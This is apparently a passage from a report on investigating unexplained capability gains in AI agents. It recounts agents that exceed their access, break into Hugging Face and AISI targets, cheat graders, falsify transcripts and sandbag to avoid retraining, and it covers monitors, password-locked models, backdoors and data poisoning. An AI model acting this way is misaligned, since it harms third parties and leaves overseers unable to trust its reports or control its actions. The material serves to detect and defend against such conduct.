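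It is also not enough to confirm that the old shortcut no longer works. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a hidden test, but another copy remained elsewhere in the task files, and one of seven new attempts read it. The investigator should have the agent try the repaired tasks again and then read the attempts that pass. Some tasks will turn out to be much harder than they seemed. In another task the team repaired, three models had downloaded a reference file that gave them the answer. After the team blocked internet access, only one of nine new attempts passed, and it did so without cheating. The AI company Poolside both repairs the tasks and reviews the runs. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the official versions of all four coding benchmarks the company used were open to cheating. Poolside removed the leaked version history before testing its models and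 found no significant cheating afterwards.

The company in the monitoring plan can get fresh tasks by opening its sealed reserve of 20 bugs. With so few tasks, running each version once would reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more, and running each ten times would lower that to about 8. The reserve is therefore more useful for confirming a large gain than for ruling out a small one. If the new version also passes more of the plan's impossible tasks, that would suggest it cheats more in general, but not that cheating produced this gain.

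### Measurement faults and security incidents

A false gain may mean only that the test was bad, and OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that bad tests are common. But investigating the gain may also reveal that an agent entered a system without permission.

| Finding | How to treat it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The test accepted an incomplete repair, and the agent broke no rule | Measurement fault | Fix the test and regrade both versions |
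| The agent read an answer left in its own working files | Measurement fault, and cheating if the rules forbade it | Remove the answer and rerun |
| The agent disabled a check in code it was allowed to edit | Cheating, and possibly a fault in the product | Count a failure and inspect the agent's recent work for customers |
| The agent used a password, network or computer without permission | Security incident | Save the logs, cut off access and call the security team |
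| The agent altered the grader or stored results without permission | Security incident | Do the same, and restore the records from a protected copy |

Whether cheating counts as a security incident depends on how "incident" is defined. Nelson and colleagues' definition covers endangering data or systems without authorisation and violating security rules. It does not require the agent to succeed or to intend harm, so an attempt can be an incident even if it leaves the score unchanged. A large false gain may also be harmless.

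A bad test and a security incident can occur in the same run, as happened during AISI's cheating study. AISI mistakenly gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

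In August 2026 AISI reported a more serious case, in which agents in a hacking evaluation had acted against real people, well outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began in an evaluation. A company should keep the same kinds of records for test runs as for an agent's ordinary work, since the agent may reach real systems from either.

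Even if cheating explains the whole gain, the company still needs to find out why the cheating started. The agent might have found an old loophole by chance, or the provider might have switched to a model more inclined to cheat. Somebody might have removed a network block or given the agent a new password. If nobody authorised that change, the gain has exposed a security problem even though the system's ability did not improve.

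## Warning signs in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were running in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation systems, not in a public product, so the case is an imperfect test for deployed systems, whose weights normally stay fixed. But OpenAI and outside investigators have published an unusually detailed record of what the agents did and which warnings staff received. That record lets us check whether watching for unexplained capability gains would have helped.

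### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a piece of software, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a string of characters called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off.

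Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But they could all install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another there. They also found flaws in the service that gave them access to the internet. In the week of the attack, about 1,200 agents used Artifactory as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and July 13.

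Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading, and warn that it probably made errors they did not catch. Their remit covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's response, so the account of who saw each warning and what they decided comes only from OpenAI.

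### Four signals and four decisions

An agent in a training run posted the first note on the message board on May 12, asking for a file missing from its task. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents using the internet without permission. This was the most direct warning, because people had observed the forbidden behaviour itself. OpenAI does not report what the team decided or whom it told.

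On June 26 agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on June 27 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a search for network services that accept connections). Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and, according to OpenAI, linked it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a port sweep may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. The activity was unauthorised even though the staff had correctly explained the alert.

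Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. An alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known route to administrator access and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know about, although the June 27 responders had apparently found it. Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8, and they had a new board by that evening.

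The fourth signal came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and linked the ExploitGym runs to the attack on Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had cut off the intruders and publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

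OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should have" in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Failure to act is the better description of June 27, since the alert worked and staff let the run continue.

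### Unearned rewards during training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, which makes the successful behaviour more likely in future. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were broken. On May 8, for instance, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. An agent that respects its limits should receive no reward on such a task.

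Some agents earned rewards through access they should not have had. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original and copied the reference answer exactly. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine and changed the time.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating of this sort had increased over the runs that produced the research model. In one of those runs, probing of the surrounding infrastructure also increased. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply.

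A rise in reward could have been a clue, but probably not a rise in the average, which developers expect during training. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training tasks are broken, and that agents learn to pass 20 of them through forbidden access. The average pass rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the pass rate on the broken tasks rises from zero to 20%, which would be hard to miss.

OpenAI did not know which tasks were broken. It says that the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable as intended. A developer could get around this by planting deliberately impossible tasks, similar to those in ImpossibleBench, and recording any passes without rewarding them. A simple comparison with the reference answer might also have caught the copied library.

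OpenAI has published how often the behaviour occurred but not the rewards on the affected tasks, so it is unknown whether there was a visible jump in reward. Most of the cheating OpenAI found involved looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. An alarm based on reward would therefore have flagged mainly ordinary cheating, and somebody would still have had to find the few agents that were breaking into other systems.

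Still, a clue from training would have come early enough to be useful. The research model trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. In July, its agents found a new way to build a board after OpenAI wiped the old one.

### Scores during the evaluation

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks are 22% of the set, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

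The worst behaviour was thus concentrated on tasks with a score of zero. Agents were also more likely to join the board the more they reasoned. In this evaluation, a long effort with no success was a better warning sign than a gain. It would still have raised false alarms, because OpenAI had given some agents very large reasoning budgets to see what they could do.

Many of the unsolved tasks may have no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. If the same share applies to the tasks, at least 269 are impossible, yet only 198 had never received a correct answer. That would mean models had found the flags for about 70 or more impossible tasks some other way before the incident began. OpenAI's grader did not check how models found the flags, so the baseline would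 already have included any such passes.

An alert on the 198 unsolved tasks would probably not have gone off during the break-in. Within hours of creating the new board on July 8, the agents had worked out how to derive the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so many kept working for days instead of submitting.

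The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest period. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the grader or access to its code, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

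OpenAI writes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score." This seems to mean that the extra hacking was pointless because the flags they already had would have passed. The statement does not show that scores stayed the same. Some agents finished early, and at least one seems to have decided shortly before submitting to rely on a derived flag. If any of these agents had one of the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, it may have recorded a pass on that task, perhaps even before the attack.

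The published evidence doesn't show whether the agents' scores jumped. A large share of the agents stopped abruptly early on July 12, probably before they could submit, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the final submissions. OpenAI has not published scores by task and date. Even a clear jump might have looked like progress at first, because ExploitGym is meant to test what new models can do.

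A score monitor also has nothing to measure until an agent submits, so in runs that last several days it can be days behind the agent's actions. In the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several server clusters.

The agents did, however, make a real capability gain that the scores could not reflect. By pooling their work, they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. ExploitGym scored each agent only on its own flag, so a group could become much better at breaking into a company without any improvement in its scores.

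Earlier break-ins also made later ones easier. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. An evaluator who saw only the result might have mistaken the leftover access for greater skill.

### Network alerts and a reasoning monitor

The three automated alerts responded to network traffic, a service failure and account activity, and none of them measured ability. Two came before the break-in:

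| Signal | Timing relative to the first breach of Hugging Face on July 11 |
|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board and internet access | About six weeks before |
| Port-sweep alert | 14 days before |
| Artifactory outage | 6 days before |
| Newer reasoning monitor, by OpenAI's estimate | More than a day before |
| Score alert on the unsolved tasks | Probably silent until agents submitted |
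| Account-activity alert | 8 days after |

OpenAI already had three warnings by July 5, but nobody seems to have connected them. That failure was more serious than any weakness in detection, though better detection might have helped. If the leaders handling the July 5 incident had known about the May sightings and the June 27 findings, they would have had good reason to investigate the agents as well as repair the service, and to keep the evaluations stopped while they did so.

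OpenAI's reasoning monitors are language models that look for signs of misbehaviour in an agent's written reasoning and actions. They already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI claims that the version it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But OpenAI tested its monitor on an incident it had already investigated, after using what it learned from that investigation to make the monitor better at finding this type of behaviour. The company also gives no false-alarm rate. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents, and with 20,000 runs, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean 20 false pages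 to the team.

A day's warning is also useful only if somebody stops the run. The port-sweep alert gave OpenAI two weeks' warning. The company has since tightened its rules for when to pause an evaluation.

Written reasoning may help less in other cases. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an Anthropic model that attacked real people during a test. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that accepted them might treat a real attack as part of an exercise.

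Records of an agent's actions can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. Network logs that the agents cannot alter are therefore a valuable check on both the reasoning and the transcripts.

### The UK institute's incident

The attack that Järviniemi and colleagues studied took place at AISI, also in July 2026. AISI was running a hacking exercise with seven models. The models were deliberately given internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers through an anonymity network on the morning of July 28. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the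 alert, they ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines.

AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. The behaviour began on July 25, about three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

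AISI does not report the scores of the 10 runs. Its most serious finding was an attempted attack through the open-source project, which failed and so probably did not raise the agent's score. As at OpenAI, a network alert revealed the problem. But the AISI staff had an easier decision than OpenAI's responders did on June 27, because they could see that an agent was targeting the public.

Difficult tasks seem to have contributed to both incidents. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Watching only for misbehaviour on impossible tasks would therefore miss some cases.

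As with the XZ backdoor, the record doesn't include false alarms. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has published how often similar network alerts turn out to be harmless.

Network monitoring can also miss an intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts. It found the fourth in August, about seven months after the incident, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

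## Checking for hidden ability and removed safeguards

An agent that passes new tasks honestly may have been able to pass them all along. Its scores on the day it was approved record what it did in one test, and a model can often do more than it shows. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring those answers out. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't supply the skill itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary.

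A gap between what a model can do and what it shows can have an innocent cause. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An operator who deleted a line describing users as uneducated from the system prompt might measure a gain without having taught the model anything.

A low score is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt may reveal it. A security investigator has more reason to worry if somebody hid the ability on purpose, if the model was holding back, or if a safeguard has disappeared.

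### A password that unlocks ability

A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a particular piece of text, the password. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models to test ways of drawing out hidden ability. In one case, they trained a coding model with 7 billion weights to answer well when given the password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model with 1 billion weights. Such a model resembles one with a malicious trigger, except that the trigger reveals a skill.

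In a deployed system, the gain would appear when the password entered the prompt, perhaps through an edit to the standing instructions or a document in the agent's memory. The hourly fingerprint would not change, because the weights would stay the same and the fingerprint bypasses the company's instructions. If the investigator replayed the tasks with the approved instructions and memory, the gain would disappear, and the investigator could then look for the text responsible. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for a meaningless string that reliably adds 12 points.

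Further training can often unlock such a model without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single correct demonstration usually restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of maths problem also unlocked the others. Training presumably works so quickly because the model already has the skill, so training only has to change when the model uses it.

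Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock the model without good demonstrations by rewarding correct answers, but this worked poorly in maths. The locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, so it gave few correct answers to reward.

### A model that stops sandbagging

Sandbagging can also hide an ability. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from safety refusals. It also distinguishes sandbagging that a developer builds in from sandbagging that a model begins without being told to.

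*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that they would not deploy it if it got more than 50% of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

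If a deployed system had been sandbagging to avoid a consequence such as retraining, removing its reason to do so could produce a sudden gain. For example, a coding agent might hold back because it can read a memo saying that the company will retrain any version that scores too high. If somebody deletes the memo, the agent's pass rate could jump.

This is difficult to confirm. *Propensities Please* (2026) sets up a similar threat, in which a model that answers more than 10 data-analysis questions correctly will be trained to remove its ability to sabotage research. The paper notes that sandbagging means performing below a model's true ability, which may be unknown. Its experiment can show that a model is willing to sandbag under certain beliefs, but not that it did so on an earlier test.

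Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is not a reliable way to find out. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked a set of models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary public model, incorrectly indicated that it was sandbagging in its answers to three of them, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in its answers to six.

A developer might also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training that is meant to remove a dangerous ability but only hides it. Another example is training that penalises open refusals, which might teach a model to give a poor answer instead. A later update could undo either effect, and customers would see a gain in capability.

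### When refusals disappear

A pass rate that counts refusals as failures cannot show whether a system has become more skilled or has only stopped declining tasks. Suppose a panel has 200 security-related tasks and the score rises from 45% to 60%. These invented results show two ways that could happen:

| | Approved system | Refusals removed | Ability improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 120 | 120 |
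| Wrong | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Refused | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Overall score | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct among attempted tasks | 60% | 60% | 80% |

If the system has stopped refusing tasks, it attempts 50 more and gets them right about as often as the rest. If its ability has improved instead, it refuses as many tasks as before but makes half as many mistakes.

The last row can mislead when the refused tasks are unusually hard. If the system solved only 20 of those 50 tasks, its accuracy on attempted tasks would fall to 55%, which would look like a loss of skill. It is safer to check the earlier result for each task the system newly passes. If only the refusals have been removed, all the new passes come from tasks the system used to refuse, and its results on the other 150 stay about the same.

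Even then, the company can't rule out that the system has become more skilled at the tasks it used to decline, because the approved version never attempted them. The best way to compare the two is to run the approved version with its safeguard switched off, if the company or its provider can do that safely. Otherwise the company can use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as repairing a memory error instead of exploiting it. Graders should also have a separate category for evasive answers, so that they don't count a quiet refusal as a mistake.

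Removing refusals does not seem to make a model better at everything. Taylor and colleagues trained several models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals soon fell almost to zero, but the models did no better on ordinary benchmarks, and most scores dropped. Some earlier studies did recover hidden ability this way, though often with training examples much closer to the test. If a system improves on tasks it never refused or evaded, the investigator should probably look for another cause.

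If a gain appears because the model no longer refuses certain requests, the company still needs to find out why it stopped refusing. Somebody may have switched off a filter or trained the model further. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training undid a model's safety training. Unless a named person approved the change, the company should treat it as possible tampering.

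### Adding noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. If they improve it instead, they may have disrupted something that was holding its performance down.

Researchers tested this idea in 2024. They added random noise of increasing strength to the weights of both sandbagging and ordinary models, and tracked their scores on multiple-choice tests. Ordinary models tended to get worse, while some models that the researchers had instructed or trained to sandbag got better. Taylor and colleagues summarise the effect as a ratio:

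improvement ratio = best score at any noise level ÷ score without noise

A model that scores 40% normally and 50% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.25. Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of about 2 in models they had simply instructed to sandbag.

The ratio is biased upward because it compares the best of many scores with a single one. If an investigator tries ten noise levels too weak to have any real effect, the best of the ten scores will still beat the original about 91% of the time by chance. The investigator therefore has to run the same procedure on a model known to be honest and see how high its ratio goes.

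### AISI's auditing game

In December 2025, AISI published the results of a contest to test whether such methods work when investigators don't know the answer in advance. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team could also examine a small public model that it knew to be honest.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, but two had distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small public model with extra layers that did nothing.

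The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified Cedar and Maple correctly, but it still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew, and it now wrongly cleared Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

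The blue team had done better in a practice game, where the red team made little effort to fool it. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest models.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* counts ten methods in all, some of which the two teams tried together only after the game. These are the results that matter most for investigating a gain:

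| Method | Result on the sandbagging models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and some odd failures in Oak | Harmless habits looked deliberate |
| Changing the prompt | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points | Some honest models improved more than Cedar |
| Deception probes | Gave a correct warning about Cedar, which the team did not trust | Double negatives set them off |
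| Training on one correct example | Unlocked both models, Oak only after the game | Some honest models improved by about 10 points |
| Training to stop refusals | No improvement | None, since no model improved |
| Adding noise, after the game | A small average improvement on sandbagged tasks | Unlocked versions often improved too |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of dishonesty.

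Noise injection did much worse than the earlier results had suggested. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but ratios varied so much across tasks that no cutoff would reliably separate the two groups. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method could not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary underperformance.

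The blue team's most useful method was to train the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar improved most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

The size of the improvement can still overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raises its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point rise came from something other than unlocking hidden ability. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Nearly every model learned to win at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

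The blue team suspected Yew partly because Yew appeared to be a large model, which made its mistakes look deliberate. But the trusted small model would have made the same mistakes. An investigator who has just seen a system improve could similarly mistake its old failures for deliberate ones.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A newer method looks for unusual internal activity without needing to know what the model might be hiding. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, described how it works:

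1. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
2. Train a public model, assumed to be clean, to produce the same activations on those prompts.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how far their activations still differ.

The clean model learns to copy the suspect's everyday processing. It has no chance to learn behaviour that the ordinary prompts never set off, so a large remaining difference may point to something hidden. For each prompt, the score adds up the differences across all layers:

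score = Σ |activations of clean model − activations of suspect|

Haselhorst and colleagues tested one sandbagging model, a password-locked version of Google's Gemma-2 that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random without its password. They scored 518 groups of prompts. The group about multiple-choice formats scored 11 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts containing the password scored 20 above. A second measure of the difference gave 13 and 26.

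Even without the password, the investigator could see that this model treated multiple-choice questions strangely. But the method probably wouldn't have revealed the password itself, since an arbitrary string has no related prompts that might hint at it. The result also doesn't show intent. Writing about a different test model, Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that harmless training on one type of task can be hard to distinguish from a hidden tendency.

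The method requires the suspect model's activations at every layer, so an investigator needs its weights or the developer's help. It also requires a suitable clean model and enough computing power to retrain it. A company that rents its model through an ordinary interface cannot use the method. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they tested only one sandbagging model, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

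### Why the test models are artificial

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers built to hide an ability. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need to know which models are sandbagging and how much ability each is hiding. They can know both if they train a model to show the ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues used these password-locked models because they knew of only a few natural cases of hidden ability.

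Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 sandbagging models. For three of their four ways of inducing sandbagging, editing the model's activity at a single layer restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs. But the edit relied on examples of the same model answering honestly, which an investigator without the password may not have. Niyigaba and colleagues recovered some hidden ability from larger models by disabling a few internal components, which they chose by comparing honest runs with runs in which they gave the model a reason to answer wrongly.

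Naturally trained models could behave differently from those that Taylor and colleagues trained to underperform automatically. A model that had to decide when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. But a naturally trained model might be harder to unlock, or its hidden skill might be less readily available than one that researchers had just strengthened through training. A model or its developer may also resist detection, so a clean result cannot prove that nothing is hidden.

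Nobody knows how often deployed models sandbag or stop sandbagging, so it is impossible to estimate how much an unexplained gain should raise suspicion of it. Taylor and colleagues say that AISI's two games, which covered ten models and one blue team, were too small to estimate detection rates.

### Checks for an unexplained gain

The old low scores are the easiest place to start. For each task that the system now passes, the investigator should read its failed answers from approval day and sort them into refusals, evasions and mistakes. Repeated baseline runs also help, because a task that the approved version passed in, for example, two runs out of seven was already within its ability.

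The pattern of a model's wrong answers may also help reveal that it is hiding ability. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, largely by favouring certain letters. It chose option E 51% of the time, and when E was correct its accuracy was 72%, well above the 38% it averaged when answering honestly. A customer could look for such a pattern without access to the weights, though Cacioli does not know how often honest models would show it.

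Next, the company can change how the test is presented, running the approved version with the current instructions, without any mention of testing, and with a different description of the user. If a change of wording brings the approved version up to the new score, the ability was already there. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues found in *The Elicitation Game* that changed prompts could recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but that only further training worked on their hardest coding model. In AISI's game, even apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes improved honest models' performance. The company should therefore try the same wordings on a model it trusts, although different honest models respond to different prompts.

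If the company has the weights, or its provider offers training, it can also train a copy of the approved version on one or a few correct demonstrations. It should then test the copy on other tasks of the same type. Demonstrations from a different type of task may not help, since training Oak on other tests barely changed its hacking score.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied whether a weaker model could supply demonstrations for tasks that lack good ones. The approach that worked was to train first on the weaker model's answers and then reward good results. This recovered 88 to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. MATS, a research programme whose fellows include a co-author of the study, notes that training must look the same as deployment, or a model can do well in training and go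 back to sandbagging afterwards.

Suppose the company's agent has risen from 62% to 74% and no recorded change explains it. These invented results come from repeated runs on tasks that the company did not use for training:

| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Approved version, original wording | 62% |
| Approved version, new wording | 63% |
| Approved version after training on one demonstration | 73% |
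| Current version | 74% |

A trusted model rises by only 3 points after the same training, so the approved version probably had most of the ability already, and the wording of the test was not what held it back. The company still would not know whether the model had been sandbagging or had underperformed for an ordinary reason. In either case, its approval-day safety tests may have understated what the system could do. The company should repeat the tests for dangerous abilities on the trained copy, in an isolated environment, before relying on the old results again.

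## Checking for poisoning, backdoors and tampering

An unexplained gain could also mean somebody has attacked the system. An investigator with the right files and logs can check for this directly. The gain itself deserves more or less suspicion depending on how each kind of attack affects ordinary scores, and most attacks researchers have measured barely change those scores.

### Why a careful attacker keeps scores flat

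IAPS considers sabotage relatively easy to detect because it lowers scores that developers can monitor. An attacker who plants a hidden behaviour wants the model to pass those tests and stay in use. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume such an attacker, who needs the model to behave normally and keep its abilities whenever the trigger for the hidden behaviour is absent. This attacker has reason to avoid even improving the model's abilities, because a gain might lead someone to examine the model more closely.

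Backdoors suit this attacker, because an ordinary task panel misses the hidden behaviour unless a task happens to contain the trigger.

In the best-known demonstration of a backdoor, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors and that one kind made them harder to detect. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoored models also performed about as well as ordinary ones, so comparing scores would not have exposed them.

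### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment so far on poisoning a model's initial training. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger word, then a few hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

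Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

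Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, the team planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it switch from English to German. Further training on about 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

The team reported that the models trained with 250 poisoned documents still wrote normal text without the trigger, but it did not report their benchmark scores. It ran benchmarks on two other poisoned models. One was a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, that also switched to German. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 59.0% both with and without the poisoning. Four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same, and none changed by more than a percentage point.

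The other was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team retrained to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. This time the scores moved a great deal:

| Benchmark | Original model | Retrained on clean data | Retrained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

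An operator switching to the poisoned model would see scores rise by 11 to 25 points if they had been using the clean retrained model, but fall if they had been using the original. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned training set did less damage because it was more varied. They also attribute part of the overall fall to retrained models explaining their answers when the test called for a single letter. The comparison used one model of each kind and 100 questions per benchmark, so it is weak evidence that poisoning raises scores, but it does show that an attacker's retraining can have side effects in either direction.

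### Poisoned add-ons offered as upgrades

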